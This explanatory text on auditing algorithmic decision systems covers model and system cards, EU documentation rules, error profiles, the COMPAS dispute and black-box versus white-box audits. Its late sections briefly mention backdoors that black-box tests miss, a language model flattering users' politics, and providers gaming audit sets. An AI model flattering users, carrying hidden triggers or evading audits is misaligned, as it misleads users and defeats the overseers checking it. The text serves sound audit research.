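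When a model's target is only a proxy for what matters, its list of inputs needs as much scrutiny as the target. For example, people who live near a hospital might use more care without being sicker. Including distance to the hospital could then improve the model's cost predictions while making it worse at choosing patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects the results in the hospital case.

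### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Researchers and companies have developed several standard formats for documenting how a system was built. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes one modelled on the sheets that come with every electronic component, which list its characteristics and test results. The datasheet's questions follow the life of a dataset: why it was created and who paid, what it contains, how the data were collected, cleaned and labelled, what it should be used for, and who distributes and maintains it. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. For instance, a creator who calls a sample representative must describe how they checked.

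Gebru and colleagues also want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the answers because the work is meant to make people think. The lender's staff might have noticed the problem with postponed payments if they had needed to describe their labels in a paragraph. But Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. The comparison with electronics is weakest here, because an engineer can test a capacitor using methods specified in international standards, while someone who receives the lender's datasheet without the loans has no data to check it against.

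Model cards describe a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as demographic groups), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results should cover individual groups and combinations of groups.

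The case of Emma DeGraffenreid illustrates why results need to be reported for combinations of groups. In 1976, she took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors over discrimination against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, so it could not be discriminating. But the secretaries were White women and the factory workers were Black men. A lender that reported results for women and for group B, but not for women in group B, could hide the same problem.

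The format requires less detail about training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to provide details, and then ask for a minimum, such as how the data are distributed across groups. They do not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods. A lender could follow the format without disclosing that its training data contained no refused applicants.

Many developers now attach model cards to the models they share on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, but the contents vary. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found explicit material on intended uses, limits or risks in 12 of 18 popular cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that roughly 60 per cent covered excluded uses.

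The companies that build the largest language models publish system cards, which are much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in 2026, is 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card covers how often the model refuses harmless requests, how it responds to users who talk about suicide, and how well it resists malicious attacks when acting on a user's behalf. Yet the news article *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A reader can therefore learn a lot from the card about how the model behaved in tests, but very little about how Anthropic built it.

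EU law requires a separate document that fills part of this gap. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data used to train the model.

System cards also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision clarified which alignment tests the company had built after training, and expanded a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Both points affect how much weight a reader should give the results. OpenAI lists its revisions in a change log, so readers of the first version can see what changed. Anthropic keeps a similar list for the Fable 5 card, where it explains that certain concerns in the card relate to an earlier version of the model's safeguards.

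A company's judgement can also change between cards. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises system cards for having no standard structure, which makes products hard to compare, and for mostly describing the model while leaving out the software around it. The second criticism would apply to the lender. Before an application reaches the network, another program might fill in any missing income with the average for the applicant's postcode. A card about the network alone would not mention this program, even though its estimate could determine who gets a loan.

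### What Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes documentation a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, technical documentation must exist before a system goes on the market or into use, and must stay up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain, where applicable:

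1. a general description, including the system's purpose, provider, version and instructions for use;
2. a detailed account of development, covering the design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and the tests, with dated and signed reports;
3. the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy overall and for specific groups, the unintended outcomes that the provider can foresee, and the risks of discrimination;
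4. why the chosen measures of performance are appropriate;
5. the system for managing risks;
6. changes made during the system's life;
7. the technical standards applied, or the solutions used in their place;
8. a copy of the formal declaration that the system complies with the law;
9. the plan for monitoring performance after release.

A lender could write most of this about a network it cannot explain. The second point requires a provider to state what its system optimises for and give the reasons for its main design choices, which would cover the fact that mattered most in the hospital case. The third and fourth points would make it harder to report only a single accuracy figure. None of the nine points expressly requires the provider to say who approved the system's use, although the people responsible for the tests must sign the reports.

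Some of the requirements are harder to meet. The second point includes "the relevance of the different parameters" and an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret the outputs. If "parameters" means the network's weights, nobody can state the relevance of each one. If it means the 400 inputs, the lender could supply average scores from SHAP or a similar method, but the resulting rankings can change with the method or the training run. The lender should explain how it calculated the scores and how much they varied, so that a regulator does not treat them as settled.

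The documentation is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether products comply. Article 11 does not require the lender to show it to applicants or journalists. Smaller companies can supply the same elements in a simplified form, which may leave a regulator with less detail about a small lender than about a large one.

### How an outsider could check the documents

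The party under scrutiny supplies everything in such documents and has reasons to be vague. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, the makers of a hiring algorithm claim to respect "fairness", but a general description would not reveal whether the training data favoured one group. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in an inaccessible form, can also make a process more opaque, whether or not the organisation intends this. Regulators can respond to both problems by asking for specific statements that could be proved false. "We took care to use balanced data" is nearly impossible to refute, but a regulator with the loan files can check a claim that 8,400 of the 60,000 loans went to group B.

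A regulator with access to the original files can also check the labels. It could pick 200 loans at random and compare each label with the borrower's bank records. If 2 per cent of all the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.98^200, or about 1.8 per cent. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 2 per cent were wrong. This check works only if the lender kept the raw records as well as the cleaned data, and a datasheet includes a question about that.

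Documents also go out of date, often because someone changes the software and forgets to update the paperwork. Kroll notes that many engineers consider tests some of the best and most current documentation of a system. A written claim that the network predicts 91 per cent of loans correctly may no longer be true if the network has changed. If the lender hands over the model and the 12,000 held-back loans, an examiner can run the test again and see whether the figure is still 91 per cent. The regulator can also compare dates. If the validation report were dated after the approval of 3 March, the regulator would know that the head of credit approved the network before seeing the final results.

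A document can also accurately describe a safeguard that does little. In the hospital case, doctors reviewed the algorithm's suggestions before patients joined the programme, and a document could truthfully have listed this as human oversight. But 19.2 per cent of the patients who joined were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. To discover that a safeguard is weak, an examiner needs data on outcomes and a chance to question the staff who carry it out. Access to the documents, data and staff connected with a system, but not to the model itself, is called outside-the-box access.

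Even with all this access, an examiner could not be sure that the documents describe the model in use. The lender might retrain the network in June and keep the March documents, which would then accurately describe a network no longer used to decide applications. To rule this out, the examiner would need a log of which version made each decision, and some way to verify that the log is genuine.

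## What do error rates and outcome statistics reveal?

A lender's documents describe what its staff meant to build and how they tested it. Learning how the network treats applicants in practice requires counting its decisions and comparing them with borrowers' later repayment. Nobody needs to understand the network to do this, and Cofone and Strandburg want these figures disclosed before anything else.

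### The error profile

A lender makes a wrongful refusal when it turns away someone who would have repaid, and a wrongful grant when it lends to someone who does not repay. (Many writers call these errors false negatives and false positives, but they disagree about which is which.) A system's error profile gives the rate of each error, overall and for each group.

Imagine that the lender somehow knew how all 10,000 applicants would behave if they got a loan. It could then sort a year's decisions like this:

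| | Loan granted | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | Correct: 6,084 in group A, 700 in group B | Wrongful refusal: 156 in group A, 700 in group B |
| Would not repay | Wrongful grant: 78 in group A, 70 in group B | Correct: 1,482 in group A, 730 in group B |

The network makes 1,004 mistakes, an error rate of about 10 per cent. That is close to the 9 per cent in the validation report, so a manager who saw only the total would have no reason to worry. But 234 of the mistakes concern the 7,800 applicants in group A, and 770 concern the 2,200 in group B. The network is correct for 97 per cent of group A but only 65 per cent of group B. Cofone and Strandburg use these two percentages to show how a good average can hide poor decisions about a minority.

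The figure of 65 per cent does not show which mistakes the network makes. In the table, 700 of group B's 770 errors are wrongful refusals. The network refuses loans to half of the 1,400 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 2.5 per cent of such people in group A. If the numbers of wrongful refusals and wrongful grants were swapped, the network would still be right about 65 per cent of group B, but it would refuse only 70 good borrowers and lend to 700 people who could not repay. Wrongful refusals stop people from buying a car or starting a business, while wrongful grants leave them with debts and bad credit records. Cofone and Strandburg add that wrongful grants can harm the rest of the group later, because the defaults enter the data lenders use to build their next models.

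### From published figures to further disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose a procedure with four steps:

1. The developer of a system for important decisions calculates its error profile. The organisation that uses the system publishes the profile and the outcomes for each group, along with the method of calculation and how well the test data represent the people concerned.
2. If the two kinds of error are clearly out of balance, or one group fares worse than another, a regulator or court presumes that the decision-maker has put its own interests before the public's.
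3. The decision-maker can rebut the presumption by justifying the figures.
4. If it fails, it must disclose more, in stages that depend on what the earlier disclosures showed.

Some imbalances are easy to justify. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting innocent ones, and wrongly denying a family food stamps probably does more harm than wrongly granting them. A difference between groups may also arise because the developer has less data about one of them and could get more only at great expense. Cofone and Strandburg would have the public or its representatives, not the developer, decide whether the additional data is worth the expense.

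Other imbalances arise because one kind of mistake does the decision-maker little harm. When a borrower defaults, the loss appears in the lender's accounts, but a good applicant whom it refuses goes elsewhere. The lender in the example might argue that it errs towards refusal because a default costs it more than a lost customer, but that would not explain why it refuses 2.5 per cent of good applicants in one group and 50 per cent in the other.

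If the lender had no better answer, it might next have to publish the target variable and the sources and make-up of its training data. An independent auditor or expert agency, bound to confidentiality, could then examine the code and validation tests, and a court could see the rest under an order that keeps it from competitors. Cofone and Strandburg warn that these intermediaries have interests of their own, so it matters who pays the auditor.

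### Would publishing the figures reveal secrets or help people cheat?

Firms commonly object that disclosure would let competitors copy their systems and let applicants game them. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosing an error profile would do neither. A rival that reads the lender's table learns how often the network is wrong, but nothing about its inputs, weights or training that would help the rival build a copy. An applicant can't learn from the table what to change on her form.

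For a table this coarse, the reply is convincing. Its only commercially useful fact is that the lender turns away 700 creditworthy people in group B. A rival might advertise to them, but the lender would lose only customers it had already refused. Finer tables carry more risk. If the lender published its wrongful grants by branch and loan purpose, and a third of one branch's home-repair loans had been wrongly granted, a fraudster would know where to apply and what purpose to state. A cell covering only two or three people could also expose their finances. The lender could avoid both problems by publishing figures for broad groups and giving the detailed breakdown to a regulator.

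A system's error rates also help a regulator judge a firm's objections to further disclosure, such as the need for secrecy or the risk of gaming. Cofone and Strandburg think a firm with a very accurate system has the best claim to secrecy, because it probably invested heavily, whereas a system that often makes both wrongful grants and wrongful denials contains little worth protecting. Gaming leads to more wrongful grants, so a lender that already tolerates many of them is not very believable when it says it fears gaming.

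Trade secrets may also last longer for decision systems than for most products. The law lets competitors take a product apart to learn how it was made, which usually limits how long a secret lasts. A lender's network never leaves the lender, so rivals may never be able to do this, and the secret could last far longer than the lender needs to recover its investment.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about an algorithm's pattern of errors concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS produced the secret score in the Wisconsin sentencing case. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that Northpointe would not disclose the specific calculations, so ProPublica's reporters studied the results.

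ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. According to Northpointe's guide, the score predicted new offences within two years, so the reporters counted new arrests in that period. They treated scores above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as "higher risk". They had two years of records for 7,214 defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

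| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

The first row corresponds to wrongful refusals and the second to wrongful grants. COMPAS misclassified 36 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of White defendants, so comparing overall error rates would have shown little difference. But the harsh mistakes affected mostly Black defendants, and White defendants benefited more often from the lenient ones.

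ProPublica's reporters found matching errors in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important mistake in the datasets on reoffending within two years, which many other researchers have reused. ProPublica's exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. Critics also thought the cut-off of 4 was too low, but the racial gap widened when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating.

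In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. Its defence relies on the third row of the table, which shows that when COMPAS rated someone higher risk, it was right about equally often for both groups. This property is called predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS by showing that it was approximately calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their group. Without calibration, a score of 7 could mean a greater risk for one group than for the other, and a judge would have a reason to consider race when reading it.

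ProPublica and Northpointe both had correct figures, but they divided by different totals. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk by COMPAS, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people rated higher risk reoffended.

### Why both standards cannot be met

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a program with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it never rates a non-reoffender higher risk. To prove this, consider a group of N people. Let p be the share who reoffend (the base rate), L the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk, H the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates higher risk, and V the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend.

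The program correctly rates p(1 − L)N reoffenders as higher risk. They make up a share V of everyone with that rating, so the program must also have given it to p(1 − L)N × (1 − V)/V people who do not reoffend. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives:

H = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − L)

In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. Suppose that, in both groups, 60 per cent of the defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, and 40 per cent of those who reoffended had been labelled low-risk. The false positive rate, which is the share of defendants labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend, would then be 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for White defendants. The developer could make the false positive rates equal only by letting the accuracy of the high-risk label or the share of reoffenders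 labelled low-risk differ between the groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about the scores themselves. Calibrated scores can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Coming close to meeting all three conditions (calibration and the two equal averages) requires coming close to one of those cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, including by a human judge or a scorecard that anyone can read, so a full explanation of COMPAS would not have settled the dispute.

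Somebody has to decide which standard of fairness matters more, and the answer may depend on what happens to people with high scores. If a court keeps them in jail, a mistaken high score takes away the freedom of someone who would not have reoffended. If a high score leads to an offer of help, the same mistake does less harm. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. ProPublica's figures gave good reason to question COMPAS, but they could not settle whether it was fair.

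However, the theorem does not account for every difference between groups. In the lender's table, 20 per cent of group A and 36 per cent of group B would not repay. If the network's refusals were as reliable and its wrongful grants as rare for group B as for group A, the same equation would give 80 wrongful refusals in group B, but the network makes 700. Different base rates account for only a small part of the gap, and the lender needs another explanation for the rest.

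A regulator could use this calculation to apply Cofone and Strandburg's presumption. Nearly every imperfect system will treat groups with different base rates unequally in some respect, so a presumption triggered by any inequality would apply to almost all of them. The regulator could instead ask the lender to justify only the inequality that base rates do not explain. That would put Northpointe's preferred standard first, and the regulator should say so openly.

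### Refused applicants never show whether they would have repaid

The lender could not complete its table, because it cannot tell which refusals in the right-hand column were wrongful. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses data from the online lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications. Repayment is therefore unknown for 86 per cent of the applications.

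The invented lender made 770 loans to people in group B, and 700 were repaid. It could truthfully report that 91 per cent of its decisions to lend to group B were correct. Its accuracy across all group B applicants, including those it refused, is 65 per cent. From its records, the lender could tell only that this figure lies between 32 per cent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 97 per cent, if none would. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair credit models are for all applicants.

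Default rates can even mislead outsiders about which group a lender favours. The lender refuses half of group B's good applicants, but an outsider might conclude that it is too generous to group B because about 9 per cent of its borrowers in that group default, compared with 1.3 per cent in group A. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains why default rates are a poor test. Even a lender that estimated every risk perfectly and refused everyone above a 10 per cent risk would usually see different default rates, because one group might have many borrowers just below the limit and the other few.

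Statisticians have tried to fill in the missing outcomes. One method needs a "shadow variable", a fact about applicants that predicts repayment but did not otherwise affect who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger one, and found no usable shadow variable in either. The problem is a general one, because a lender that wants to predict repayment will use any fact that helps, and the fact then affects who gets a loan.

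Approval rates do not have this problem because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, they do not depend on repayment and can be measured directly. The lender approves 79 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B, a parity gap of 44 percentage points. An auditor could estimate this gap from outside by submitting test applications. Cofone and Strandburg would let a large gap support the presumption when error rates are unavailable. A gap in approval rates is weaker evidence than a gap in error rates, because the groups may differ in creditworthiness. A network that made no mistakes would approve 80 per cent of group A and 64 per cent of group B, which would still leave a gap of 16 points.

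Coots and colleagues tried to avoid these difficulties by comparing returns on 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, and loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. The platform seemed to charge Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much.

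The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women, which fits the pattern in the profits. Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, but US law forbids lenders from doing this. The profit test also has a serious limit because it covers only the loans that a lender makes. A lender that rejected minority applicants at random and charged the rest fair prices would pass the test.

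### Biased records, unknown groups and changing conditions

Error rates are only as reliable as the outcome data used to calculate them. COMPAS's critics and defenders both measured reoffending by new arrests, and Cofone and Strandburg point out that racial bias affects who gets arrested. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the racial difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing, and some of COMPAS's mistaken high-risk ratings look like correct predictions.

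Cofone and Strandburg say that if two groups have the same error profile, it is reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased. That is true only if the profile measures errors against the right outcome, which may differ from the target variable. For the hospital algorithm, an error profile based on its target variable, the cost of care, would have looked fair.

The lender may also not know which group each applicant belongs to. US law generally bars lenders from collecting this information for loans other than mortgages, so Coots and colleagues estimated race from surnames and location, and gender from first names. Wrong guesses usually make groups look more alike. If the lender mistook 440 typical members of each group for members of the other, the measured parity gap would fall from 44 to 33 points. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates may greatly understate racial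 disparities.

Error rates also change over time. A network trained when jobs were plentiful may misjudge people in a recession. The lender also has to wait a year to observe the outcome that the network predicts, so a profile published today describes decisions made at least a year ago, possibly by an older version of the network. The profile should state which period and version it covers.

### Estimating what the lender cannot observe

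Cofone and Strandburg accept that error profiles will often be approximate. A decision-maker can look back at how earlier decisions turned out, use its test data, or review a sample of cases more closely than usual. The lender could pick 100 refused applications at random and ask experienced loan officers to reassess each one. This would cost little and might expose obvious mistakes, but the officers would still be guessing about repayment, and they might share the biases of those who made the original loans.

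The lender would learn more by granting loans to 100 randomly chosen applicants from group B whom the network had refused. In the example, about 49 of them would repay. A sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so the lender could estimate that between 560 and 840 of its 1,430 refusals in group B were wrongful. That estimate is imprecise but enough to show a serious problem. However, about half of these borrowers would default, and some would end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Smaller loans would limit the harm, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than the one they asked for.

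Some decision-makers will say that they do not know their error rates. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a failing in itself and suggest that regulators might ban a system whose user has no information about its errors. They add that a duty to publish error rates would create new information, since developers would have to calculate the rates before anyone could use their systems.

This is a fair demand on a large lender that has never tried to count its mistakes. Lenders should not be penalised for not knowing exactly how refused applicants would have behaved, so the duty should be to make a reasonable estimate. A credit union with 40 applicants from group B a year could not make a useful estimate alone, but a supplier that sells the same network to 50 credit unions could combine their results. A regulator that accepted any profile would encourage lenders to publish the most flattering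 one, such as the 91 per cent for group B. The duty to publish the method is therefore essential, because it lets readers see that the figure covers only granted loans and leaves out every wrongful refusal.

### Language models that write assessments

Some systems do not give a yes-or-no answer. For example, a lender might have a language model read each application and write a paragraph about the applicant for a loan officer. The usual error profile cannot be calculated for a paragraph. Cofone and Strandburg suggest instead measuring whether mistakes tend to go in one direction, whether they affect some groups more than others, whether assessments are equally reliable for each group, and how accurate auditors judge the assessments to be.

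The lender could take a random sample of the paragraphs, remove any sign of the applicant's group, and have reviewers check each statement against the file, counting separately the mistakes that favour the applicant and those that harm her. If the model left out a recent pay rise in 12 per cent of the relevant files from group B and 3 per cent of those from group A, the lender would have found a bias against group B without reducing the paragraphs to a score. The lender could also check whether applicants the model calls "a moderate risk" repay equally often in both groups, although it would again know this only for those who got loans.

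These measures depend more on judgement than a count of defaults does. Two reviewers may disagree about whether "irregular income" is a fair description of a nurse who works extra shifts, so the lender should have several people review the same paragraphs and report how often they agree. The model may also write a different paragraph each time it processes the same file, so reviewers need to see several versions. The lender should also count the officers' decisions, because an officer may ignore a misleading paragraph or give too much weight to an accurate one.

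## What can an auditor learn by testing the system from outside?

The lender calculated its error profile from its own records. An auditor can get an independent figure by submitting applications to the network and counting the answers. This requires only black-box access, which is permission to submit inputs and see outputs, so it works even if no one can explain the network's weights.

### A black-box audit step by step

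Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender is too quick to refuse first-time borrowers from group B. The audit has five steps:

1. Choose a population and a property. The population is everyone who applied for a first loan last year. The property is the parity gap between the two groups. The auditor decides in advance to tolerate a gap of up to 5 percentage points.
2. Build an audit set, the finite list of cases to test. The auditor picks 200 first-time applicants at random from each group.
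3. Submit the cases. The auditor runs all 400 applications through the network and records each answer.
4. Compute the statistic. The network approves 120 of the 200 applicants from group A and 100 of the 200 from group B. The approval rates are 60 and 50 per cent, so the gap is 10 points.
5. State the uncertainty. A different 400 applicants would have given a slightly different gap, so the auditor reports a range.

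The width of the range depends on the standard error. For two approval rates p and q, each measured on n cases, the standard error of the gap is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n). Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 5 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 10 points, in each direction, so the true gap among first-time applicants could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 20 points.

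The auditor needs four times as many cases to halve the margin. A margin of 1 point would take nearly 19,000 cases per group, and only 2,200 people from group B apply in a year. If the lender supplies all of last year's applications, the auditor can run every one and get the exact gap for that year. Small subgroups remain difficult to measure. A common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original one, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that this is unreliable when the sample is extremely small.

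The choice of cases can matter as much as their number. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) defines passing an audit as keeping the gap within the tolerance on a given audit set, so a pass applies only to that set. If the auditor replaced half of the 400 applicants with people so wealthy that the network approved them all, the approval rates would rise to 80 and 75 per cent, and the gap would shrink to 5 points although the network had not changed. Random selection from real applications avoids this problem, but the auditor then needs access to the lender's files and a way to tell which group each applicant belongs to.

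An auditor can also use early answers to decide what to ask next. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) compares this approach with random sampling for testing language models. An auditor who must hand over all the questions at once cannot use it. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) analyse a procedure with this restriction in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

### Who has to prove what

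The auditor measured a gap of 10 points and tolerates 5, but the lender has not necessarily failed the audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which abandons its starting presumption only if the evidence against it is strong. If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, 400 cases are too few to find against the lender, because a true gap of 5 points would produce a measured gap of 10 or more about 16 per cent of the time. If the auditor presumes that the lender does not comply, the lender fails on the same results, because they do not show that the gap is below 5 points.

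The presumption also affects how much data the lender will want to hand over. Under a presumption of compliance, the lender does best to supply very few cases, since a small audit can rarely prove a violation. The auditor would need about 1,200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Under the opposite presumption, the lender has a reason to supply plenty of data. Cen and Alur add that a test can yield statistically significant evidence against its presumption but never for it. This makes it unclear what a law means if it simply requires a statistically significant audit, as New York City's rules on hiring software do.

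Auditors usually want to check more than one property, which raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a fault, a blameless lender has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. The auditor should therefore report every check, including those the lender passed.

### Changing one thing at a time

A parity gap may arise only because the groups differ in, say, income. In paired testing, the auditor tries to remove such differences by submitting two applications that differ in one attribute and comparing the answers. The lender's network does not receive applicants' ethnic group, so the auditor might change the postcode from a district where most people belong to group A to one where most belong to group B.

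Suppose the auditor does this with 200 applications. The network gives the same answer to both versions in 190 cases. In nine cases it refuses only the version with the group B postcode, and in one it refuses only the other version. The postcode therefore adds a net 8 refusals in 200, or 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin is much narrower than in the first audit because the auditor compares each applicant with an almost identical one. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, even one changed answer proves that the postcode made the difference in that case.

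These results are hard to interpret because the inputs are correlated. People who live in different districts also tend to pay different rents and travel different distances to work. If the auditor changes only the postcode, the second application may describe someone with a city-centre address and a village rent. The training data will have included few such people, so the network's answer is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. If the auditor also changes the rent and everything else correlated with the postcode, the two applications differ in many ways, and some of these differences, such as the rent, may be legitimate grounds for refusal.

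A paired test can also miss discrimination. The network may have learned to infer an applicant's group from a combination of the other 399 inputs. Those inputs are the same in both versions, so the network would treat both as coming from the same group, and the auditor would find no difference.

Even when the answers differ, the auditor may not know why. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, give three possible reasons: the program may have a special rule for one of the inputs, the two inputs may naturally fall into different categories, or the decision rule may be very sensitive to small changes. The auditor can test for this sensitivity by making trivial changes, such as adding a tiny amount to the applicant's income. If these also change 10 answers in 200, the network is unstable. The only remaining evidence that the postcode matters would then be the nine-to-one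 split, which would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's structure without its weights, each of which can expose faults. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's procedure for ranking posts counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a "like". This unintentionally promoted emotional content, and the company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. If an auditor had examined the procedure early, the company might have had to justify that choice.

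But developers can produce many different models from the same data and with the same procedure, so none of these three things shows how the model in use behaves. Only the trained model can show that, and black-box access is the weakest form of access to it. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. It has practical advantages too:

- it reveals little about the developer's trade secrets;
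- the auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen, including before the system's release;
- the same test works on any kind of model, so a regulator could use it on 50 lenders and keep using it when one of them replaces its network;
- it is cheap, whereas asking a firm's whole hiring staff to reassess a pile of applications would take a lot of time, and they might not answer honestly.

Cen and Alur also say that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this assumes that the provider is honest. They concede that a black-box auditor cannot learn from outputs what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or whether the network's refusal of a particular person was unreasonable.

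Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, think these blind spots are too large. An AI system has so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones to try, and their guesses bias the results. Black-box methods also can't reliably find backdoors, hidden flaws that only a special input triggers. The table lists what two further kinds of access would add. Its safeguards come from Casper and colleagues and from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

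| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it adds | How to provide it securely |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and internal computations; the auditor can also train the model further | Faster searches for failures; tests of what the model represents internally; discovery of dormant abilities | Run the auditor's programs on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave; or let the auditor work in a secure room on site |
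| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, details of use and the developer's own test results | Better-aimed tests; ways to trace a fault to its source; evidence of how responsibly the developers acted | Document rooms on site, accounts that expire, logs of the files the auditor opens, confidentiality agreements |

White-box access speeds up searches because the auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how much the output would move if each input changed slightly. Suppose the auditor is looking for applicants whom the network refuses for trivial reasons. From outside, measuring the effects of all the inputs on one application would take about 400 queries, and the auditor would have to repeat them after every step of the search. With the weights, the auditor can get all 400 effects from a single calculation.

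White-box access also lets an auditor run tests that do not depend on picking the right applications. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could train a second program to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to users' politics than any list of answers that show no flattery. The lender's auditor could look for applicants' group in the network's internal activity in the same way. However, if the second program failed to detect the group, it might only have been too weak, and if it succeeded, that would not prove that the network used the information.

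The main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues point to other fields that manage this risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. Remote access is harder to secure, because an auditor who never sees the weights might still reconstruct them from other information, such as the products of the weights and the signals they multiply. Designing a remote service that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

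The two positions overlap. Cen and Alur expect some audits to need more than black-box access, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. A regulator still has to decide what access to demand by default, and that decision should depend on what the audit is meant to find out.

### What each kind of access is worth

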